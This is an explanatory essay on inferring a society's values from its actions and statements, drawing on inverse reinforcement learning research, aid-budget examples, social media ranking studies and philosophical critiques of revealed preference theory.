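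Californian egg buyers fit the design well. The same people chose which eggs to buy, which affected about one hen, and how to vote, which affected 40 million. If they had the same values, and so the same reward function, in both settings, the difference in their behaviour shows roughly how much they care about a single hen. Mark Sagoff's claim that people shop as consumers and vote as citizens implies that the reward function differed. The theorem cannot settle that disagreement because it assumes the reward function is the same in both settings.

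### The planner and the reward

All these results assume that the agent tries to get what it wants and more or less succeeds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. In their framework, behaviour comes from a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer has to infer both from behaviour alone.

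Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. A fully rational agent with reward R behaves the same way as an agent with the opposite reward, −R, that always picks the option it values least. An agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed habit can also behave this way. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

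A government that spends little on aid could therefore be any of the following.

| How it decides | What it wants | What low aid would mean | How it would judge a rise in aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | Other things more than aid | It has what it wants | Worse |
| Always picks the worst option | Aid more than other things | It fails every year | Better |
| Repeats last year's share | Nothing | Nothing about its values | No better or worse |
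| Chooses fairly well, but underrates what aid achieves | Aid, to a moderate degree | It spends less than it would if better informed | Better, up to a point |

The budget fits the second and last rows equally well, though most people would find the second absurd and the last plausible. This is because the noisy choice rule depends on β multiplied by an option's value, and that product stays the same if both change sign. Researchers exclude the agent that always does the opposite of what it wants by assuming, rather than learning from the data, that β is positive.

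Watching the government in more situations doesn't resolve the ambiguity, though it did for the two donors. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. If any reward might be the true one, whatever an adviser does risks at least half the worst loss that any course of action could cause.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

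When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that preferring simpler pairs leads to the wrong ones.

Running a planner on a reward to compute the behaviour takes hardly any extra code, so no pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. But the agent with a fixed habit is almost that simple, since its program is the behaviour plus a reward of zero. So is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does.

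They argue that a realistic pair has to be longer because it must specify every bias and its exact size. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include that difference and many others. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's view changes over time, so the account needs information that the behaviour does not contain.

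The paper presents this last step as a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. But the argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on a conjecture. Adding just two minus signs turns a sensible planner and reward into their opposites. So even if the true pair were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple, and acting on that opposite reward would mean doing the reverse of everything the agent wanted.

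Some critics suggested counting running time as well as length, but the agent with a fixed habit runs as fast as any other. Others would require the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. That excludes the most obvious wrong pairs, but it allows new ones in which the agent follows a habit in some situations and is rewarded for whatever it does in the rest.

### What has to be added

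People often agree about what others want and when they have made mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation, such as which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. Economists also make one when they infer preferences from choices. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this assumption can go too far, because failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that the agent wanted to fail, so the donors who missed the 0.7 per cent target did not necessarily want to miss it.

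Judging the carbon tax campaigns in Washington State also requires a normative assumption about which influences on a voter are legitimate. The votes alone cannot show whether the adverts informed voters or overrode their values.

Looking at how the agent decides can also help. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would show whether she was calculating from the cards or studying Bob. Cabinet papers can show how a government reasoned, as the memos to President Nixon did for the American refusal to accept an aid target. But the reader has to trust that the words mean what they seem to, and officials may write a value-for-money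 assessment after the minister has decided.

Another kind of evidence comes from agents whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, even when it includes mistakes. Researchers can do this with people in a laboratory who are paid to reach a set goal, but they have no comparable set of governments whose true values are known. A central bank with a legal inflation target comes closer than most public bodies, but its behaviour may be a poor guide to a parliament's.

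### False beliefs and weak will

A modest version of the same idea allows for a few specific mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model that treats all mistakes as random noise would predict the smoking well but infer that the person wants to smoke.

One inverse reinforcement learning model allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, a person takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, because 110/2 is only 55. But she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, and will change her mind when the thirtieth day arrives. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

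Evans and colleagues tested their model on an agent that walks through a small town with a vegetarian café and doughnut shops. Over three trips, the agent eats doughnuts twice and visits the café once. A standard model infers that it prefers doughnuts. Their model, which allows for the possibility that the agent gave in to temptation, narrowly reverses that conclusion, giving a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

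The researchers also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. The participants rated explanations involving temptation highest. This shows that the model's inferences resemble people's, but it doesn't show that people are right. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the model works because some of our normative assumptions are built into it.

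Weak will could explain part of the record on aid. Suppose a government values a cost or benefit d years away by dividing it by 1 + d, and that raising aid costs it 4 in the year it acts and brings a benefit of 6 a year later. Ten years ahead, the cost is worth 4/11 and the benefit 6/12, so the government sincerely promises to raise aid. When the year comes, the cost is worth 4 and the benefit 3, so it postpones the increase. The five European governments that missed their own 2015 deadline for giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid may have done the same.

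An insincere government, or one replaced by its opponents, would leave the same record. A sophisticated government that wanted to keep its promise would try to limit its own future choices, as the agent in the study does when it takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts. Britain's 2015 aid law looks like such an attempt, and a government that wanted only praise had less reason to pass it. But the law constrained ministers only weakly, since they could miss the target and explain why.

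### When the model of choice is wrong

Later research has examined how much a wrong model of the agent affects the results. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers small errors, where the agent is slightly mistaken about its own objective or slightly more or less consistent than the observer assumes. In these cases, the recovered reward works about as well in new settings as the agent's own behaviour would.

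The paper also shows that a wrong guess about how consistently an agent chooses multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. If a government chooses twice as consistently as the observer thinks, aid, health and defence will all appear to matter twice as much to it. The ratios between them stay correct, so the observer still gets the government's priorities right. Comparisons between governments are less reliable, because one with a steady budget process would seem to care more about everything than one whose budget changes erratically from year to year.

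Larger errors are harder to detect because an observer with the wrong model of how an agent decides still gets a definite answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this answer need not be the agent's actual reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that if a model omits part of the agent's situation, the inferred reward can wrongly include the agent's beliefs and constraints. For example, an observer whose model of Nigeria's budget omitted debt service would mistake money owed to creditors for evidence that the government places little value on health.

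Beliefs are hard to infer from behaviour even when the model includes them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour reveals an agent's beliefs about the world, and treats those beliefs too as only partly identifiable. This weakens the comparisons between circumstances described above, because they depend on what the government thinks its money will achieve. For the same reason, the calculation from the American aid budget could not distinguish low concern from an expectation that the money would be wasted.

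### A society with no single reward

IRL assumes one agent with one reward function, which may not describe a society. If majorities prefer aid to defence, defence to health, and health to aid, no reward function can rank the three options as the majorities do. An IRL program given a record of these preferences will still return a reward function and treat the cycle as noise.

Unequal power distorts the answer even without cycles. Suppose 80 of 100 citizens would each gain 1 from more aid and the other 20 would each lose 1. If everyone has equal influence, the total is +60 and the government raises aid. If each of the 20 has five times as much influence as each of the 80, the total is 80 − 100, or −20, and the government cuts aid. The total would also be −20 if 60 citizens opposed aid, 40 favoured it, and all had equal influence. IRL would infer the same dislike of aid from either budget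 alone, even though most people in the first society want more aid. Kaufmann and colleagues found that lobbying predicts aid better than public opinion does, which suggests that this problem arises in practice.

A researcher could apply IRL to each citizen separately and add up the results, but the sum needs weights. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) emphasises that somebody has to choose them, and that equal weights are a value judgement too. The units are also a problem, because consistent choosers appear to have larger rewards. A simple sum would therefore give decisive people more say than hesitant ones who care just as much.

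In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) describe a society as several groups instead of summing across all its members. Their method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, for example on which of two acts is safer, but differ in how much they care about it. It learns a separate reward for each value, sorts people into groups, and gives each group a set of value weights that add up to 1.

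The method learns mainly from stated comparisons. Each agent compares pairs of recorded behaviours and says which it prefers overall and which better serves each value. The researchers consider it risky to learn values from behaviour alone, because the result may identify the best actions but not rank the others. That would be a serious gap when studying aid budgets, because most fall well short of any pledge.

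They tested the method only on simulated agents, whose weights they had set. In one simulation, 15 firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs, with three agents for each of five sets of weights. In the other, 28 drivers balanced reaching their destination, safety and comfort, with two agents for each of 14 sets of weights. The researchers held back half of each agent's initial comparisons and checked whether the weights of its group predicted them.

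| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| True sets of weights | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found, over ten runs | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall preferences predicted correctly | 97% | 91% |
| Same, for the best rival method | 92% | 89% |

The method predicted preferences well, but it merged the drivers' 14 sets of weights into about five groups. The researchers accept some merging because they want a concise description, but it could hide a small minority within a larger group. The method was less accurate about what the values meant to the drivers. It correctly predicted 89 per cent of their judgements about reaching the destination and 75 per cent of those about comfort.

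Real citizens would be harder to describe. They make mistakes when they compare options, and they may disagree about what "safety" or "fairness" means. Their weights may also change with the situation, and the method does not yet allow for such changes. The researchers have tried an earlier version on real data, but only for one-off decisions. Even a perfect list of groups would not show how much influence each has over the budget. That would have to come from evidence about lobbying, voting and who holds office.

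## Weighing statements and spending together

Observers cannot separate what a government wants from how it decides using its behaviour alone, so they need other evidence, such as its many statements. Research on how robots learn from people offers a way to use both kinds of evidence without ranking them in advance, as people often do when they trust deeds over words or treat the words as the true values and the deeds as lapses. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a robot can interpret much of what a person does around it, including talking to it, as a noisy choice made for a reason.

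### Speech as a kind of choice

To interpret a person's choice, an observer needs to know what options she had and what each would lead to. Both are fairly clear for a purchase. For speech, such as an instruction to a robot, the options are the things she could have said, and each leads to whatever the robot would do if it complied. The chance that she picks an option is then proportional to exp(β × value of what it leads to), the same noisy choice rule that applies to budgets.

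Suppose a person can switch a robot off or leave it running. Switching it off is worth 0 to her, and what the robot is about to do is worth either 3 or −3. At β = 1, she presses the switch 5 per cent of the time if the value is 3 and 95 per cent of the time if it is −3. If she presses it, the odds that the robot was about to do something bad rise by a factor of about 20. If she leaves it running, the odds fall by the same factor, provided that she was watching and could reach the switch.

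The same calculation works for any signal. An observer divides the chance of seeing the signal if the person has one set of values by the chance of seeing it if she has another, then multiplies the odds that she has the first set rather than the second by the result. A speech or a billion dollars of spending that is equally likely under both sets has a ratio of 1 and gives no evidence for either.

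What a speaker could have said but didn't also helps show what they meant. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but anyone who wanted that would have told it to stand still. The drafters of the 1970 aid resolution could have made the 0.7 per cent target as firm as the promise, in the same paragraph, to increase aid. They chose "best efforts" instead, which suggests that some governments did not want to commit to the number.

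Jeon and colleagues add that the choice of signal is also evidence, because someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it or talk to it. A donor can sign a declaration, publish a dated plan or pass a law. If it has only ever signed declarations, it has passed up two options that would have made it easier to hold to account.

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid if the signals are independent once the person's values are fixed. They tested this on simulated people moving through coloured grids. Watching someone choose a whole route was most informative at first, and asking them to compare two routes became more useful later, for settling details. But these simulated people never made mistakes or misled anyone. The formula has a separate reliability parameter, β, for each kind of signal, and an observer of governments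 would have to estimate each one.

### What the authors of a pledge had in mind

A pledge states a goal, and people usually write goals with particular circumstances in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt paths. The robot then comes to a pool of lava, which Alice never considered, and it may drive straight in if it follows her function literally.

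Their remedy is for the robot to treat the function as evidence of what Alice wants. They assume that

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the results in the expected setting).

In a world without lava, a function that penalised lava would produce the same routes as one that ignored it. Alice's function is therefore no evidence of whether she minds lava, and the robot should keep both possibilities open. If it plans for the worst case among the goals that remain plausible, it goes around the lava. In simulations with lava on 5 per cent of the test map, this robot avoided the lava more reliably than one that followed the stated goal literally.

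The 0.7 per cent aid target dates from the late 1960s, when economists thought that poor countries were short of capital. A government might have wanted to give 0.7 per cent of its income indefinitely, or only to supply capital until poor countries could save enough themselves. It would have accepted the target and planned to raise aid in either case, so its acceptance is little evidence of which goal it had. By 2003, according to Clemens and Moss's rerun of the original calculation, developing countries as a whole no longer needed the capital. A government with the temporary goal could then have cut its aid without changing its values. On this view, acceptance in 1970 is decent evidence that a government wanted aid to rise at the time, but much weaker evidence of what it would want in 2026.

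Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a case where two sensors agreed about the terrain during training but disagreed later, so a literal robot could follow the wrong one. Aid statistics have a similar problem. If the drafters pictured money going to poor countries, they had little reason to distinguish that from what donors might count as aid. Germany reached the target in 2016 partly by counting money it spent on refugees at home, which fit the definition of aid better than it fit the target's presumed purpose.

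Governments have restated the target many times, though, in different circumstances. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats goals that a designer writes separately for different settings as separate observations and combines them. By that logic, the Sevilla Commitment of 2025 is new evidence if the delegates, who knew about refugee costs and the demands of defence, reconsidered the target. If they copied it from earlier texts, the number of restatements is weak evidence of anyone's values.

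The comparison with Alice fails in one important way. She expects the robot to act on what she writes, so a badly chosen goal will hurt her. But a minister may sign a target for the credit, without expecting anyone to act on it. The model omits this motive, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it also omits systematic bias in how people state their goals.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A country gives either high or low weight to foreigners' welfare, and believes either that aid works or that most of it is wasted. An observer starts out thinking all four combinations are equally likely. She then sees a small aid budget, an official declaration of concern for the world's poor, and a survey in which most people say aid is wasted.

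The table gives the budget's probability in each case. The declaration has a probability of 0.9 if the weight is high and 0.6 if it is low. The survey result has a probability of 0.8 if the country believes that aid is wasted and 0.3 if it does not. To update, the observer multiplies each combination's probability by the probability of the new evidence under that combination, then rescales the four results to add up to 1.

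| Weight on foreigners | Belief about aid | Chance of a small budget | After the budget | After the declaration | After the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Works | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| High | Wasted | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Low | Works | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Low | Wasted | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| **High, in total** | | | **0.34** | **0.44** | **0.50** |

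The small budget lowers the probability of a high weight from 0.50 to 0.34. The declaration then raises it to 0.44, and the survey raises it back to 0.50. If the declaration had been equally likely whether or not the country's weight was high, it would not have changed the probability.

Unlike the other evidence, the survey result does not depend on the weight, so if the observer had seen it before the budget, the probability of a high weight would have stayed at 0.50. It matters after the budget because a small budget is surprising only from a country that cares about foreigners and thinks aid works, and the survey makes it more likely that the country spent little because it doubts aid works. Had most people said that aid works (with chances of 0.7 and 0.2), the probability of a high weight would have fallen to 0.32.

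The observer's estimate of the weight the country gives to foreigners ends where it started, but the chance that the country both cares about them and believes in aid has dropped from 0.25 to 0.02. There is now nearly an even chance that the country cares and is holding back only because it expects waste, so it might be worth giving it evidence that aid works.

Vaguer evidence would have changed her estimate less. Americans call some programmes wasteful and still want to expand them, so a question about waste may not distinguish well between beliefs. With chances of 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, the survey would have raised her probability of a high weight only from 0.44 to 0.45.

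She could also go badly wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. The declaration multiplies the odds on a high weight by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Ten independent declarations would multiply them by about 58, which would raise the probability from 0.34, its value given the small budget, to 0.97. If officials wrote the first declaration and copied the other nine from it, the probability should rise only to 0.44, the same as for one declaration.

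### Cost, audience, knowledge and power

The probabilities in the example depend on judgements about how each statement or action came about, because there is no formula for them. Four considerations matter most.

A burdensome commitment is better evidence of a country's values when the burden is heavier for countries that care less. Suppose a country with a high weight has a 0.5 probability of passing a law that restricts its ministers, and a country with a low weight has a 0.1 probability. Both are less likely to pass the law than to make a declaration, but passing it multiplies the odds of a high weight by 5. In the example, this would raise the probability from 0.34 to 0.72. A burden alone is not enough, which is why Nigeria's health agreement with the United States is weak evidence of its values despite the penalty for breaking it.

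When an audience rewards a statement, the statement can become almost useless as evidence of what the speaker values. Suppose a donor that cares about foreigners gains 1 from declaring its concern, while an indifferent donor gains nothing from doing so. At β = 1, the caring donor makes the declaration 73 per cent of the time and the indifferent donor 50 per cent, so a declaration multiplies the odds that the donor cares by about 1.5. If applause adds 2 to each donor's gain, the figures rise to 95 and 88 per cent, and a declaration multiplies the odds by only 1.08.

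The applause also makes refusal more informative. An indifferent donor is 1.9 times as likely as a caring one to stay silent without the applause, and 2.5 times as likely with it. The American refusal to accept the aid target may therefore be more informative than other countries' acceptance. But a government that took its promises unusually seriously might also have refused.

The same budget can mean different things depending on what the actor believed. If the observer in the example had been certain that the country thought aid worked, the small budget would have lowered the probability of a high weight from 0.50 to 0.11. If she had been certain that the country thought aid was wasted, the probability would have fallen only to 0.46. Finding out what officials believed may therefore be more useful than collecting another year of spending data. Statements also depend on beliefs, as when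 Americans overestimate aid twentyfold and then ask for less of it.

Finally, an action is evidence of values only to the extent that the actor could have done something else. A government that must pay its creditors first will do so however much it values hospitals. If a development minister sincerely promises more aid but does not control the budget, her speech is good evidence of her own values but poor evidence of her government's.

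### Clicks and survey answers on Twitter

Social media companies can see what people do with a post and ask what they think of it. They mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent reading, which treats engagement as a sign of what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared that ranking with users' answers on Twitter, shortly before it became X.

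The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each participant, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. The recent tweets served as a baseline that already reflected some of the participants' deliberate choices, since they had chosen whom to follow.

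In Twitter's earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets. Their behaviour therefore showed a preference for the ranking, but their answers showed no preference for the political tweets it selected. In the preprint of the same article, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely tweets in the baseline varied. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

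The researchers then built a timeline for each person from the collected tweets that person had most wanted to see. These timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but they may also have contained more political content that the reader already agreed with, which could strengthen loyalty to one's own side. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore also harm society.

This last part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the new timeline. If they had, they might have found it dull and left. Readers may also have said they disliked hostile tweets because that is the respectable answer. The same readers judged how angry a tweet was and whether they wanted more like it, which makes the results somewhat circular. GPT-4, a language model, separately labelled the tweets' content, with broadly similar results, so the circularity probably does not explain the findings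 about content, though it could still affect those about readers' feelings.

Clicks mislead partly because people often click on impulse. Milli and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that contrasts impulse with what users value on reflection, and suggests how a platform might detect that it is serving the first at the expense of the second. Suppose one post has an impulsive pull of 2 and a reflective value of −1, while another has a pull of 0 and a value of 1. A user who follows impulse at β = 1 opens the first post 88 per cent of the time. A platform that takes her clicks as a measure of value would rate the first post 2 higher than the second, when on reflection she would rate it 2 lower. More clicks would make the platform more certain of the wrong ranking, but one honest survey reply would cast doubt on it.

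Platforms already combine the two signals to some extent. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies predict users' survey answers and include the predictions in their rankings, and that this can keep users coming back. Engagement still dominates, partly because companies have far more clicks than survey answers. Milli and others had earlier proposed using passive engagement only to the extent that it is consistent with, and helps predict, what users say they want. The platform would then use a small number of statements to decide how to interpret a large number of actions.

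Different actions may also need different interpretations. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Posts the algorithm promoted tended to express values that users ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15.

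Likes and reposts correlated with users' stated values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. Replies showed almost no correlation (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to object. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so an algorithm could count objections as approval and show users more of what they were arguing against.

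That explanation is plausible but unproven, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. They had only 961 usable acts of engagement from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement. In a replication, the promoted posts again conflicted with Democrats' stated values but very slightly matched Republicans'. Likes and replies are both actions, but in this study likes were a much better guide to what users said they valued, so an observer cannot assign one reliability to all actions and another to all statements.

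### Asking about choices that people never face

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks researchers should rely much more on what people say. In *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025), he considers how to learn people's social preferences, such as how much they value equal opportunity for others, and doubts that their everyday choices will reveal much about these preferences.

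He supports this with a short proof. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on what she gets for herself and on how society distributes opportunities, and that she always prefers to do better for herself if the distribution stays the same. Suppose also that nothing she does alone can change the distribution. She will then choose whatever is best for herself, however much she cares about everyone else. Two workers with the same wage and the same taste for leisure will work the same hours, even if one would vote for sweeping redistribution and the other against it, so no one could distinguish them from their employers' records. The Californians who bought caged eggs and voted to ban them were in nearly the same position.

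Manski notes that small donations to large charities conflict with this result, since donors give up money even though each gift hardly changes anything. Donors may enjoy the act of giving, like the donor government that gained from funding a clinic regardless of what happened to the patients. If so, the donations are evidence of generosity but do not show how much donors value the outcome.

The proof applies to individuals and not to governments, which can change the distribution. When Britain moved 0.2 per cent of national income from aid to defence, it changed what many people received. Doubting inferences from budgets therefore requires a different argument, which Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, give. A choice shows only that the chooser liked the chosen option at least as much as the others available. It does not show how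 she ranks the others, and economists have to make unrealistically strong assumptions to infer the rest of her preferences.

Survey researchers can offer people choices that no budget does. They could ask Americans whether they would rather cure one American or five Ethiopians of the same disease, with every cure certain to work. This would avoid most of the doubts about waste and the value of a dollar that affected the calculation from the American aid budget. Varying the number of Ethiopians would show roughly how many Ethiopian cures each respondent values as much as one American cure.

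Health economists already use hypothetical choices to value states of health. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses these values to assess the benefits of new treatments, and the health service considers those assessments when deciding what to fund.

The weakness of Manski's proposal is that people overstate what they would pay when they do not have to pay it, and by amounts that differ from one good to another. A respondent who chooses the five Ethiopians only to look fair loses nothing by doing so. Manski and Mullahy accept that stated choices may differ from real ones, especially when the question leaves out information that people would have in practice. Manski's remedy is to ask respondents how likely they are to make each choice. If every voter thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she will support a carbon tax once she knows the details, a yes-or-no poll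 could show 100 per cent support, while the average of the stated probabilities would be a more realistic 60 per cent. Asking for probabilities helps with missing information, but it does little about respondents who want to look good.

In the Swiss citizenship study, hypothetical choices from the best survey design closely matched how voters had treated applicants of different origins, but badly understated how often voters rejected applicants. A survey about curing Americans and Ethiopians might likewise show which considerations move people, such as nationality or the number of lives, more reliably than exactly how much weight they give a foreigner's life. Researchers could check that weight by giving some respondents real money to divide between patients in the two countries. Unlike answers to an ordinary poll, these choices would cost something and affect the result.

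## Whether revealed priorities should guide what is done

If researchers paid Americans to divide real money between patients in Ethiopia and the United States, they might learn fairly precisely how much Americans value an Ethiopian's life relative to an American's. Congress would still have to decide whether to use that number when it sets the aid budget.

People who judge a society by its actions often combine two claims: that actions are better evidence than words of what a society wants, and that what it wants settles what it ought to do. A person can accept either claim without the other. A campaigner may agree that Britain prefers defence to aid and think the preference is wrong. A democrat may think that the public's wishes should decide, yet trust a referendum more than a budget as evidence of those wishes. Economists have often combined the two claims. Dalton and Ghosal describe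 standard normative economics as assuming that the preferences a person's choices reveal also represent her best interests.

### The case for deferring to choices

Johanna Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) gives several grounds for deferring to people's choices. Getting what you want may be what is good for you, or you may be the best judge of what is good for you. Even if you are mistaken, overriding you may fail to respect your autonomy. The autonomy argument doesn't require people to choose well, so evidence of bad choices does not refute it. It applies best to decisions that mainly affect the chooser, such as how a Mexican family spends its PROGRESA money, and less well to an aid budget, which mainly affects people who did not choose it.

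Another reason to let revealed priorities guide what is done is distrust of what people say. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines a man who insists that he loves classical music, while his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. Most of us would believe the listening history over the man. But this supports only the claim that actions are better evidence of people's priorities than words are. The man may wish he listened to more concertos, and his listening history can't show whether he is right to wish it.

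Budgets also have democratic authority because voters can remove the people who write them, so a citizen who dislikes a lawful budget still has some reason to accept it. This authority covers the decision a parliament made, but not the welfare weights an economist later infers from it. No member of Congress, for example, ever voted to count an Ethiopian as 1/2000 of an American. The next parliament has the same authority to decide differently, so democratic authority gives officials a reason to carry out this year's budget, but not to copy its implied values into future ones.

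The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a different defence in "The Case for Mindless Economics". They argued that economics should test its theories only on choices, so evidence from brain scans or psychology can suggest a theory but not test it. They also objected to economists using such evidence to tell people what would make them better off, which they called "a form of social activism". In their account, standard welfare economics takes people's preferences as given and evaluates how well institutions perform.

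Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) disputes both arguments. Stock prices alone can't show whether investors have become more afraid of risk or more pessimistic about profits, but surveys of their expectations might. Combining people's choices into a measure of welfare also requires deciding whether to count everyone's gains equally or give priority to the worst off, which is as much a moral opinion as preferring happiness to choice. A defender could answer that Gul and Pesendorfer were discussing one person's welfare, not how to add up many people's. But it is still a moral opinion that people are better off when they get what they would choose. In any case, an argument about what economists should study doesn't establish what a government should do with the results.

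Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) responds to the objection that nobody can identify preferences from choices without considering what the chooser believes. Thoma accepts that economists need some information about people's minds to describe the options they choose between, but argues that preferences themselves can still be understood in terms of behaviour. This claim about what "preference" means in economic models does not imply that people benefit from getting what they choose, or that governments should give it to them. Her 2021 paper on welfare treats people's interests as something deeper than their preferences.

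*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes three things the theory's name can mean: a research programme that derives utility functions from choices, the claim that economists should use only evidence about choices, and the claim that preferences are only patterns in choices. Beck rejects the third, partly because an event cannot cause itself. If "I prefer falafel" means only that I choose falafel, my preference doesn't explain my choice.

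A similar problem arises when a government cites its preferences to justify its spending. Suppose "Nigeria prefers roads to clinics" means only that Nigeria chose to spend its money on roads. A minister who defends the spending by citing that preference is then saying that the government should buy roads because it does. The preference can be a reason for the spending only if it is something more than the choice, such as a judgement that roads would do more good. Others can then ask whether that judgement is correct.

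### Commitment, belief, deprivation and malice

In papers published in 1973 and 1977, Amartya Sen attacked the assumption that people's choices show what is good for them. The later paper includes a joke about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, then complains when he takes the large one. But when the second boy asks which apple he would have taken, the first says the smaller one, which is the one he got.

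In Amartya Sen's "Rational Fools", a boy lets another boy choose between two apples and complains when he takes the large one, though the first boy says he would have taken the small one himself. If choices revealed welfare, the first boy would have nothing to complain about, because he got the apple he would have chosen. Sen explains that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment, because he thought it was the right thing to do, even though he wanted the large one. A government may likewise honour a treaty it regrets. It may also repeat last year's spending out of habit, without judging that the spending is right or that it serves anyone.

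Economists can reply by broadening preferences to include moral commitments. Overcoming Bias' *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* makes roughly this claim in its title, though the post quotes an economist who denies that justice reduces to satisfying preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman also lets preferences cover everything that people consider relevant to a choice, but he denies that satisfying them always makes people better off. This reply works if the aim is to learn what a society values, since its commitments are among its values. But economists who make it concede Sen's point about welfare, and it doesn't help with habit, because a clerk who copies last year's percentages expresses no commitment to them.

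Hausman's own objection to revealed preference theory is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that she likes wasabi will predict her future behaviour badly. Thoma's solution is to describe the options as the chooser sees them, so Sam chose what she took to be avocado cream. This saves the theory, but an observer must know what Sam believed before interpreting what she did. Someone who wants to respect Sam's choices also has to decide whether that means serving her more wasabi. The same problem arises when voters support cuts to aid because they think it takes a quarter of the budget.

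Better information may not be enough if people have learned to want very little. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the political theorist Jon Elster, is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. It asks why a society should aim to satisfy wants that its own restrictions have produced. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a poor region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to compare their situation with others'. They then demanded better services. Officials who judged the region's needs by what these women asked for before the programme would have concluded that little needed to be done.

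The objection to this reasoning is that it lets officials dismiss any poor person's choice as a product of her poverty. A woman may want better pay as much as anyone and still take a badly paid job because her alternatives are worse. Her choice then reflects her options rather than a damaged preference. Officials can partly answer this objection by improving people's options first and then seeing what they choose. Nussbaum's example is persuasive because the women asked for more once they knew more. It would be much weaker if they had kept saying they were content while outsiders insisted they were not.

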